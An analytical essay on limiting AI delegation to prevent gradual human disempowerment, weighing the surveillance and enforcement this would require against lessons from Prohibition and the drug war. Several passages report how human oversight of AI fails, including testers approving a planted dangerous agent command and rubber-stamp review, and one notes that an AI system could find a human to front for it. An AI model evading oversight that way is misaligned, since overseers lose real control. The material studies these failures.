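# Policing limits on AI delegation, and the surveillance, coercion and concentration of power it may require

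## AI delegation and the difficulty of limiting it by agreement

AI delegation means handing a task or a decision to an AI system, with little or no human involvement afterwards. Firms already do this. Some researchers fear that if enough firms and governments delegated enough, people would lose any real influence over their own societies. Governments could respond by agreeing to cap how much anyone may delegate, but the cap would have to cover many small decisions that outsiders never see.

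A hypothetical but ordinary parts manufacturer has 400 employees. In January its purchasing manager starts using an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work on its own) to compare suppliers and draft orders, which the manager approves. By June the manager approves every order without reading it, and in September the firm drops the approval step for orders under $50,000. In hiring, software at first ranks the applicants, later interviews them too, and eventually rejects most of them, but each letter still carries a manager's name. Suppliers receive purchase orders in the usual format, and nothing the firm sends out distinguishes it from a competitor that still employs six buyers and a recruiter.

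Companies can already buy tools for delegating purchases to AI agents. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business now lets companies give agents a software budget and decide in advance which purchases go to a person. Each company sets its own rules and may let agents buy some categories of product with no human involved. An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that small, high-volume purchases would become fully autonomous, while deals of seven figures and more would always involve a human. If that is right, delegation will spread first through transactions too small for outsiders to notice. *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a similar product for mid-sized firms. In hiring, *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a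 conversation* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covers a survey of 2,832 job seekers by Greenhouse, a vendor of recruitment software. The survey found that candidates would accept AI interviews if a human reviews the result and the rules are clear, but a rejected applicant has no way to check whether a human reviewed theirs.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems seize control abruptly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) excludes dependence on AI and delegation that people can still take back. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. The parts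 manufacturer has disempowered nobody in this sense, but the worry is what happens when nearly every firm and ministry does the same.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they put more weight on the less visible fact that institutions have always needed people. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so an economy that neglected people would lose both its workers and its customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people who may refuse an order.

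Competition then gradually reduces this dependence. Once AI systems make faster and better decisions about investment or supply, a firm that insists on strict human oversight is at a disadvantage and may be unable to compete. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers must also pay taxes and minimum wages for human labour, but few comparable charges for AI. States face similar pressure, since a country that keeps people in charge of its defence and administration risks falling behind one that does not. The early stages may not look like replacement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably lose out first to teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later to fully autonomous agents.

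As institutions stop needing people, people lose influence over them. A strike puts little pressure on a firm that can run without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues cite a partial precedent in rentier states, which get revenue from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens' taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same parallel and concludes that governments must legislate before they lose the incentive to do so. The parallel is loose, because oil states vary widely in how they treat their citizens. It may also understate the danger, because every oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks.

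Where markets or governments already reward conduct that harms people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans would. Firms that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier and reversing it harder. In the extreme case, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to meet their basic needs.

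The argument so far rests on incentives and historical parallels. Kulveit and colleagues call for measurements that would track the process, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that speeds up the process and leave out political conflict and organised resistance. This seems a fair criticism of such scenarios as forecasts. But an international cap on delegation would itself be a form of organised resistance, so the objection is not an argument against one.

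### Why obedient AI does not settle the matter

Kulveit and colleagues deny that intent alignment, in which an AI system tries to do what its user or developer wants, would remove the problem. The manufacturer's purchasing agent does exactly what the firm asks, but what the firm asks for depends on its competitors, and the agent's obedience does not affect them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the scenario does not require AI systems to disobey or misunderstand instructions, or to collude against anyone.

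A more ambitious proposal would give every person an AI representative, loyal to that person alone, to bargain and advocate on their behalf. Kulveit points out in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that corporations and states would presumably get representatives too, and could pay for stronger ones. A clever citizen who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its lawyers, because companies also have to think with human brains. A cheap personal model would have much poorer odds against the most expensive corporate model. Even if the models were equally strong, a corporation's AI systems would share one set of aims and all their information, while a million citizens' representatives would each serve a different person. Kulveit concludes that representatives would help at the margin, but that people would still need something like a state committed to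 empowering its citizens.

One commenter on the essay objected that it underrates AI representatives, which might coordinate far better than human negotiators if they shared values. Nobody has much evidence either way. Kulveit's research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of unequal power but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. Another commenter proposed a giant parliament in which the government assigns every citizen an equally powerful AI, but conceded that it would work only if the government banned all unequal AI outside it. Enforcing that ban would require the same policing as a cap on delegation.

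In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson raises the most serious doubt about the whole argument. Davidson argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income from them flows to human owners, and the people who run the leading states and companies stay in charge. Most people might lose their influence, but power would be extremely concentrated among humans. The few dozen people at the top would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to strike a deal with each other. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

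Kulveit and colleagues' partial reply is that formal authority can outlive real control. Politicians may go on signing laws that AI systems drafted, on advice from AI systems that no human can assess. This does not quite explain why a head of government would fail to see the loss of control coming, and on that narrow point Davidson has the better case. Nearly everybody loses influence on both accounts, but the disagreement matters to anyone designing a limit. On Davidson's account, the danger is a small group that no one else can check, and the body that enforces the limit could become that group.

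### Why a limit is the natural remedy, and why it invites cheating

In a collective action problem, each member of a group does better by acting in a way that leaves the whole group worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models automation as a problem of this kind, in which the harm is lost consumer demand. Suppose N identical firms share a market. Automating a task saves a firm an amount *s*, but the displaced worker then spends less, which takes *ℓ* out of the market. The firm bears only *ℓ*/N of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest. In the simplest version, where every task is equally easy to automate, a firm therefore gains by automating whenever *s* > *ℓ*/N, while the firms as a group gain only when *s* > *ℓ*.

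In an illustrative case with ten firms, automating a task saves a firm $60 but reduces demand by $100, a loss shared equally by all ten. A firm that automates alone gains $50 per task and costs each of its nine rivals $10. If all ten automate, each ends up $40 per task worse off than if none had. Yet a firm that abstains while the other nine automate loses $90 per task, so it still does better by joining them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises of restraint do not resolve it, because each firm gains by breaking its promise whatever the others do, and its rivals cannot see how much it has automated. An agreement among only some of the firms does not fully solve the problem either, because its members still ignore the losses that fall on firms outside it.

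A charge on each automated task would work in the model if it equalled the harm that the firm imposes on others, *ℓ*(1 − 1/N), or $90 in the example. A legal cap is meant to achieve the same result by prohibition. Either way, someone has to measure automation inside firms, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas observe that a tax authority, unlike a rival firm, can compel disclosure through payroll records, mandatory reporting and procurement audits. The model is simple, and its result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. The incentive problem looks worse, though, when the loss is of human influence rather than consumer demand. A monopolist in the model holds back because it bears the whole loss of demand, but a loss of influence falls on an entire society, so even the largest firm bears only a small share of it.

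The same incentives make a limit tempting to break. Unsanctioned automation, meaning AI delegation that breaks an agreed limit, gives the violator the full saving and spreads the harm over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. In an extension of the Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model where AI also raises output, a firm that automates takes market share from its rivals. It stands to gain most when the rest of the market automates little, so a cap that most firms obey increases the reward for breaking it.

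### Training, inference and compute

How AI systems are built and run determines what a cap would have to police. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as comparing two suppliers or rejecting an applicant. Both use compute, the computing power that chips supply, which engineers often count in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An H100-equivalent is hardware as powerful as one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in AI work. This unit allows one rule to cover chips of different makes and ages. A thousand H100-equivalents running at full capacity for a day perform about 9 × 10²² FLOP.

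Many proposals for regulating AI apply to training and use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which the rule takes effect. A cap on delegation would apply mainly to inference, which is harder to monitor. Only a few developers train the most capable models, and they do it in large installations, whereas inference happens whenever a customer uses one, and anyone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own machines. Mowshowitz argues that stopping the deployment of AI would take far more restrictive and ubiquitous intervention than stopping its development. He also doubts that rules requiring human oversight would hold, since an AI system can find a person willing to front for it. A manager who approves every order without reading it is already close to being such a front.

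### Two enforcement problems and a dilemma

Verification means finding out whether a rule is being followed, and enforcement means verification plus the penalties or force that follow a breach. A cap on delegation must be enforced against two very different kinds of violator.

Diffuse actors are the many firms, offices and individuals inside the agreement who could each break the limit on a small scale, though any one of them hardly matters. Governments can inspect and fine them, but they are hard to police because there are so many of them and little of what they do is visible from outside. Holdouts are states or other actors that stay outside the agreement or openly ignore it. There are few of them and a large one would be conspicuous, but inspectors have no right to enter and no court can fine them. Davidson's optimism about coordination depends largely on the parties being few and dealing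 with each other repeatedly, so it is more plausible for states than for a million employers.

The two problems make each other worse. Kulveit and colleagues note that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI and others do not, the most powerful economies may become those whose populations have the least influence. Firms in the complying countries would face competitors under no limit, and their governments would have a reason to overlook violations.

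If a limit on AI delegation is weakly enforced, firms that cheat take business from those that comply, and states that refuse to take part gain power over those that do. The limit then fails, and people keep losing influence through millions of private decisions to delegate. Strong enforcement requires inspectors or monitoring software inside ordinary businesses, and enough economic or military pressure to move an unwilling state. Whoever runs such a system knows a great deal about everyone else, can coerce them, and may become impossible to remove. Kulveit and colleagues describe a general form of this difficulty, in which people who use the state to correct the economy come to depend more heavily on the state, which is itself under pressure to stop needing them. An enforcer that automated its own surveillance and policing would no longer depend on human staff who might refuse an order.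 The same danger applies to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world argument, which holds that some technologies may be survivable only under pervasive surveillance and strong global policing.

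## Defining the forbidden delegation and the compliance needed

How much surveillance a limit requires depends on what it forbids. Inspectors can check compliance with a rule about large data centres mostly from outside, but they have to go inside a purchasing department to check who really makes its decisions.

Governments could limit delegation in at least four ways. They could cap the compute developers use to train a model, ban AI from named roles such as judge or recruiter, require a human to make certain decisions, or cap the share of work that firms automate. The more directly a rule addresses the worry about disempowerment, the harder it is for an outsider to observe whether people comply.

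### What an outsider can see

| Rule | Visible from outside | Hidden from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Large computing sites, chip purchases, power use | Small or scattered training runs |
| Ban on AI in named roles | Who holds the post, what vendors advertise | Whether the post-holder does the work |
| Duty that a human decides | A name, a signature, perhaps an approval log | Whether the person exercised any judgement |
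| Cap on the share of work automated | Headcount and output | How much of the work AI did |

A cap on training is the easiest limit to check because inspectors have few large sites to watch. But the parts manufacturer only uses finished models, so it would never break a training cap. The cap may limit how capable future models become while firms keep delegating work to existing ones.

A ban on AI in named roles gets closer. It works best where the role-holder has to appear in person, as a judge does in open court, and less well where the public sees only a name at the bottom of a letter. Legislators would also have to choose the roles. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define delegation as involving a transfer of authority and responsibility. They also list task features that legislators could use, including criticality (how bad a failure would be) and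 reversibility. They class drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, so a ban on all irreversible acts would cover most office work. A ban on acts that are both critical and irreversible looks more workable, but it would leave out small routine purchases, where delegation seems likely to spread first.

Requiring a human to make certain decisions protects human authority directly, while capping the automated share of work protects the broad participation that Kulveit and colleagues argue keeps institutions responsive to people. Enforcing either rule requires information from inside the firm, and the cap also needs a unit of measurement. If AI drafts a contract and a lawyer rewrites one clause and signs it, the automated share is nearly 100% measured by words but zero measured by signatures. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would have a tax authority compel firms to provide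 payroll records, but these show how many people a firm employs, not what replaced the workers it no longer employs.

Since March 2025, New York's labour department has required employers who file mass-layoff notices to tick a box if automation contributed. About a year later, the National Law Review found that more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. Automation may have played no part in any of them, or firms may have preferred not to admit it, and the notices don't show which. An employer could also leave the box empty in good faith if it cut staff in a weak year and then never rehired because software had covered the gap.

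### Human decisions in European law

The European Union already requires human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

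A firm could try to evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with one form of this evasion in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The company told her the score but would not disclose how it weighted the data, and maintained that its clients made the decisions. The court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because the lender decided, and the lender could give none because it had not calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. A limit on delegation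 would also need to apply without anyone invoking it, since an unread purchase order has no particular victim.

The SCHUFA ruling lets a court look past the formal arrangement, but only if the court has evidence of what happens in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The contract between SCHUFA and a bank would not have shown this. An enforcer applying the same test to hiring or purchasing would need each firm's AI recommendations alongside its final decisions. Even then, it could misjudge the firm, because if the AI is right 97% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it about as often as one who approves everything without checking.

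Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed weakening it, but EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the idea. In October, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the member states had agreed a common position on the wider package and were heading into negotiations, so the amendments were not yet law.

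*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers of high-risk systems, which include much recruitment and credit-scoring software, to design them so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for policing and border control. These requirements do not apply yet. Under the amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal in July, introduced the delay.

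Apart from the two-person check, Article 14 mostly governs what an overseer is able to do. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that anyone would press it at the right moment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce in law. It also finds that the Act does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias, because it puts the burden mainly on providers. A provider cannot control, for example, how many cases an employer gives each reviewer.

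The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to supervise a task by doing it, and lose that competence once an AI does the task instead. European regulators expect a reviewer under Article 22 to have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data. A lawyer who has only checked AI-drafted contracts for years may no longer have that knowledge, even though the job description and approval log look the same as before. The essay recommends regular hours of practice without the system, as pilots get. Firms could record those hours, which would at least give inspectors something to check.

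### What people do when they approve AI output

The most direct recent evidence comes from a company arguing for less human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its programming agent's requests for permission to act. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

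The exact percentage should be treated with some caution, since the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low at the start and the end. Ordinary users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People seem to review properly when they are asked occasionally about a whole piece of work, and to stop when they are asked every few minutes.

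Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and the company has made it the default for most individual and team subscribers. A law requiring human approval of each command would have kept the worse safeguard, which is a strong argument against such a law if its aim is to prevent accidents. Accuracy matters less if the aim is to preserve human authority, but people who approve commands by reflex keep very little authority.

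Some human review does better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against a party who never responded to the claim. Reviewers with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and they did better than the assistant alone on most of the legal requirements. Checking a file against a list of requirements is slower and more structured than clicking through prompts, which may explain much of the difference.

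*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from a survey of the field that reviewing every decision becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The known remedies it lists are to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer, require written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and keep workloads low enough to leave time to think. People do not always defer to the machine. The survey cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and later drifted back. It is uncertain how any of this carries over to AI agents in ordinary firms, because most work on oversight is either conceptual or confined to artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

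No amount of diligence would let a person adequately oversee some systems. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a person who monitors a system in real time must understand it and be able to step in before the damage is done. Some systems act too fast for that. Others produce results whose effects nobody can foresee, such as AI-written changes to a large body of software that even its developers only partly understand. A person who only approves what the system has already decided provides what they call a "veneer" of oversight. A law requiring a human to decide would, if enforced honestly, ban systems that no person can oversee. Manheim and Homewood would have firms document how their supervision works and make a substantive case that it does work, which at least gives an auditor a specific claim to test.

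An enforcer could test human oversight with planted errors, much as Anthropic did. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending overseers examples that they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. This seems to be the best available way to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. One commenter objected that such tests work for failures the tester already expects but miss institutional ones, such as when staff notice a problem but keep quiet because acknowledging it could create liability. The method is also intrusive. To test a recruiter, the enforcer has to add invented applicants to a live hiring process, which requires either the firm's cooperation or secret access to its systems.

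### Why AI use is a poor measure of lost control

The amount of AI a firm uses doesn't show whether people have given up control, although it would be far easier to count and AI providers already hold most of the figures. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, someone who uses AI to write all of their code has not necessarily lost control over anything important. Counting human approvals would also mislead an inspector into concluding that experienced users had given up control. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong.

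*Who's in Charge?* instead measured the content of AI use, rating 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential, and those were mostly about personal matters such as relationships and health. The paper does not treat deference or lost skill as disempowering in itself, and gives the example of a traveller who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. It measures what happens to one person in one conversation, not a whole population's influence over its economy. Still, it shows that even at that small scale, counting conversations would miss what matters.

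Two of its details point to problems for an enforcer. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a regulator could not rely on users to complain. Someone would also have to analyse the content of conversations to assess them. The researchers used a tool that protects privacy by summarising groups of conversations, but a regulator looking for violators would need to identify them.

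Nor does anyone know where to set a cap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. It repeats a call by Kulveit and colleagues for research to distinguish helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and to find the thresholds beyond which the loss becomes critical. Until that research exists, a cap at 30% or 60% of work would be a guess, and even perfect enforcement might not protect human influence.

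### How much evasion the agreement can survive

No enforcer will catch every violator, and whether that matters depends on how the harm arises. Some harms grow with the total amount of evasion, as air pollution does, so a few violators do little damage. Others can be caused by a single violator, such as someone who releases an engineered pathogen.

Suppose a limit covers a million firms of equal size and 99.9% of them comply, leaving 1,000 violators. If harm is proportional to total evasion, the limit prevents 99.9% of it. Now suppose instead that each violator independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe on its own. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require no more than about ten violators, or 99.999% compliance.

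Gradual disempowerment is mainly a harm that grows with the total amount of delegation. Even a thousand firms like the parts manufacturer would do no measurable damage to human influence. Bostrom's case for pervasive surveillance rests largely on technologies that let a single actor cause a disaster, so it does not apply directly to a cap on delegating office work. But an army or a finance ministry that delegated its decisions could matter more than a hundred thousand small firms, and an enforcer should hold such bodies to a much stricter standard. The harm may also rise sharply past some unknown threshold instead of growing in proportion to the total.

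An agreement can therefore live with some cheating, provided the cheating does not spread. Violators save money, however, and firms with lower costs tend to grow. Let the violators' odds be their share of output divided by everyone else's share. If violators grow faster than compliant firms by a fraction *a* each year, the odds multiply by (1 + *a*) yearly:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × (1 + *a*)ᵗ

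Violators who start with 2% of output have odds of 2/98, or 1 to 49. They reach half of all output when the odds equal 1, which takes ln 49 / ln(1 + *a*) years. That is about 41 years if *a* is 10%, and under 10 years if *a* is 50%. In either case, their share looks reassuringly small at first. It is still only about 5% after a decade if *a* is 10%, and about 13% after five years if *a* is 50%.

Enforcement can hold violators' share of output steady without catching most violators. Suppose the ratio of violating to compliant output would grow by a fraction *a* each year without enforcement. If enforcement removes a fraction *r* of violating output each year, the ratio is instead multiplied by (1 + *a*)(1 − *r*), which equals 1 when *r* = *a*/(1 + *a*). This is about 9% of violators a year when *a* is 10%, and 33% when *a* is 50%. An ordinary inspectorate seems able to find one violator in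 eleven each year, but finding one in three would take far more intrusion and would probably bring more false accusations against compliant firms. Enforcers cannot remove a holdout state's output in this way. A holdout that began with a fifth of world output and grew 10% faster than everyone else each year would reach half in about 15 years.

These figures assume that *a* stays constant, that the enforcer removes violators regardless of their size, and that their output disappears with them. If violators went back to complying instead, the required rate would be slightly lower. *a* is unlikely to stay constant, because better AI would raise it and good compliance might too, since a violator in the Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model gains most when others comply. On the other hand, larger violators are easier to notice.

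The most important assumption is that no compliant firm starts to cheat. When violators hold 2% of output and compliant firms hold 98%, violating output would rise by about half if just 1% of compliant firms started cheating in a year. Violators would gain as much in that year from a 50% growth advantage. In the early years, an enforcer should therefore probably put more effort into keeping compliant firms honest, through audits and fines, than into finding every firm that already cheats.

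## What alcohol prohibition and the drug war show

The United States has twice tried to suppress private conduct that millions of people wanted to continue. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920 until its repeal in December 1933. Drug laws have lasted longer and cover more substances. In both cases buyers and sellers wanted the trade, so neither had a reason to call the police. A cap on AI delegation would face a similar problem, since a firm and its software vendor would both gain from breaking it.

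The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) is a detailed official account of how the alcohol ban worked in practice. Congress aimed the law at the liquor trade. Federal law did not punish people for buying a drink, and it let them serve lawfully acquired liquor at home to family and guests.

### Drinking fell, then partly recovered

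Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so economists have to infer how much people drank. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used death rates, mental health statistics and crime figures that tend to rise and fall with drinking, such as cirrhosis deaths and arrests for drunkenness. They estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, climbed to 60–70% over the next several years, and hardly changed when the ban ended.

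These measures are imperfect. Cirrhosis deaths reflect a fall in drinking much sooner than a rise, because a damaged liver can partly recover soon after a person stops drinking, but new damage takes years to kill. Arrests for drunkenness also depend on how strict the police are.

Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, was more sceptical, concluding that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron suggests that drinkers may have cared little about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that illegal sellers may have kept prices down by avoiding taxes and regulation. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates across states and found that state bans had made little difference. Cirrhosis had already declined before 1920, possibly helped by earlier federal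 measures, but they still credit national Prohibition with cutting cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20%.

That would be a respectable result for a public health measure. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that the ban kept consumption per person down long after repeal, and that it did not create organised crime, which continued after the ban ended. Prohibition was much better at eliminating the open trade in alcohol than the hidden one. It closed the saloons, most of which were owned or controlled by brewers or wholesalers who pressed them to sell as much as possible. According to the commission, even in 1931 almost all the groups campaigning for repeal agreed that the saloon should not return.

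### A small force and crowded courts

The federal Prohibition service had 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930, or about one for every 43,000 Americans. Its annual appropriation rose from $7.1 million in 1921 to $15 million in 1930. About a tenth of the money went to narcotics work. These figures leave out the Coast Guard and the customs service, which also chased smugglers.

Officials who enforced Prohibition wanted far more agents. One administrator asked for 200 for a single city, and a state police chief wanted 1,000 federal agents for one state. If all 48 states had needed that many, the force would have had to be about 17 times larger. The commission recommended 60% more agents but rejected a unified federal police, because it found the political possibilities of a force that reached into every community "disquieting".

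Prohibition agents were often unfit for the work. Politicians influenced the early appointments, and in 1920 most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year while policing people who could afford large bribes. By mid-1930 the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people, about one in eleven, for offences such as bribery, extortion and theft. That count includes only those it caught. When Congress made existing staff take civil service examinations in 1927, 59% of those who sat them failed.

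Liquor prosecutions in the federal courts increased sevenfold in five years. To get through them, prosecutors in busy cities offered light penalties in return for guilty pleas, and more than eight-ninths of convictions in the year to June 1930 came from guilty pleas. In three crowded urban districts, only about 4 to 6% of convictions led to imprisonment, compared with 41% in the federal courts as a whole. A large bootlegging business could treat its employees' fines as a routine business expense.

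The Increased Penalties Act (Congress, 1929) raised the maximum penalty for making or selling liquor to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The maximum for a first offence had been six months and $1,000. Congress told judges to distinguish casual violations from commercial ones, but Time's *Dry Hope* pointed out that even a minor first offence was now a felony. The commission blamed the Act for gross inequalities in sentencing, and prosecutors kept bargaining. A five-year maximum probably meant little to a bootlegger in a city whose courts sent hardly anyone to prison.

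### Wiretaps and federal policing

Catching a large operator took much more surveillance than catching a street seller. Roy Olmstead's business in Seattle employed at least 50 people, used two seagoing ships and sold around $2 million of liquor a year. Federal agents tapped eight telephones, some in private homes, and listened for nearly five months, although wiretapping was a crime under Washington state law. Their notes filled 775 typed pages.

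In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), a majority of the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The agents had not entered anyone's property or taken anything, so in the majority's view they had not carried out a search, and the constitutional limits on searches did not apply. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, pointing out that a tap on one person's telephone exposes everyone who calls it, including people discussing lawful and confidential matters. He also expected governments to acquire subtler means of spying and thought the law should anticipate them. The Court did not abandon the majority's reasoning until *Katz v. United States* in 1967.

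The case also shows why investigators wanted the taps. Olmstead had arrangements with members of the Seattle police, who released his associates after they were arrested, and Brandeis acknowledged that the government had no other evidence against some defendants. A limit on AI delegation could create the same pressure for surveillance. If ordinary inspections catch only careless small firms, the enforcer will ask to read large firms' communications.

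The historian Lisa McGirr argues in *The War on Alcohol* that Prohibition laid the foundations of the modern American penal state. *Racism Runs Dry*, Garb's (2017) review of the book, recounts McGirr's evidence. Policing was largely local before 1920, but over the next decade law enforcement spending rose nearly fivefold and the average federal prison population tripled. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the Bureau of Investigation, used public alarm about gang violence to justify expanding the bureau. S-USIH's *Review of The War on Alcohol* adds that the federal government built up its criminal records and a professional prison administration, both of which survived repeal.

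McGirr's second claim is that federal investigators concentrated on small participants in the trade, who tended to be working-class members of ethnic minorities, while richer people could often bribe their way out of trouble. Volunteer groups such as the Ku Klux Klan made this worse. The Klan claimed to enforce the law against bootleggers, and its mobs murdered immigrants, Catholics, Jews and Black Americans. The commission said part of the inequality arose because agents could padlock a speakeasy far more easily than a large hotel with influential owners.

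The evidence for selective enforcement seems strong, but the claim about the growth of the state is somewhat overstated. The number of federal prisoners serving more than a year rose from about 5,300 in 1921 to over 14,000 in 1930. The five main federal prisons held 4,296 liquor offenders, equal to roughly half of that increase. Drug and car-theft laws account for much of the rest, so the federal government was already taking on more police work for other reasons.

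### The drug war

Most drug arrests in the United States are still for possession. NORML's *Marijuana Possession Arrests Comprised Over 20% of All Drug-Related Arrests in 2024* (2025) counts 187,792 arrests for marijuana possession in 2024, just over 22% of all drug arrests, which implies a total of around 850,000. NORML campaigns for legalisation, but its figures come from the FBI. By comparison, the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates 413,991 arrests for violent crime in 2025.

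Only about 109,000 of the 2024 drug arrests were for sale or manufacture, according to Filter's *What the Latest Chaotic FBI Data Say About US Drug Arrests*. That is roughly one in eight, although the FBI's categories are vague. Sawyer and Wagner (2026) found that possession arrests have grown over the past 20 years, apart from a sharp drop after the pandemic began, while arrests for selling have declined slightly. Police forces that measure their work by arrests have a reason to prefer possession cases, which are quick to make and easy to prove.

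Federal spending on drug control passed $40 billion a year in the early 2020s, with roughly half of it going to treatment and prevention. The street prices of heroin and cocaine, adjusted for purity, fell steeply between the early 1980s and the 2000s, while the number of Americans behind bars for drug offences grew about tenfold. Supporters of enforcement expect arrests and seizures to have the opposite effect, making drugs scarce and expensive. World cocaine production has since reached record levels. The ban itself still raises prices, since cocaine would cost far less if anyone could ship it openly, but extra enforcement seems to have done little to raise them further.

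Some methods of drug enforcement have themselves done damage. Civil asset forfeiture lets police seize cash, cars and houses that they link to drugs, often without a conviction, and in many states they keep much of the proceeds. This rewards them for pursuing property as well as dealers. An agency that enforced limits on AI and kept the fines it collected would have a similar incentive to choose rich targets over dangerous ones.

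Drug raids are often sudden and violent because a suspect can flush the evidence away in seconds. Many police forces serve drug warrants with paramilitary units that they created for emergencies such as sieges. Ordinary officers force entry too. In 2020, plain-clothes police with a drug warrant broke into Breonna Taylor's flat in Louisville, shot her dead and found no drugs. An inspector of business software would seldom need to force entry, particularly if a cloud provider held a copy of the records.

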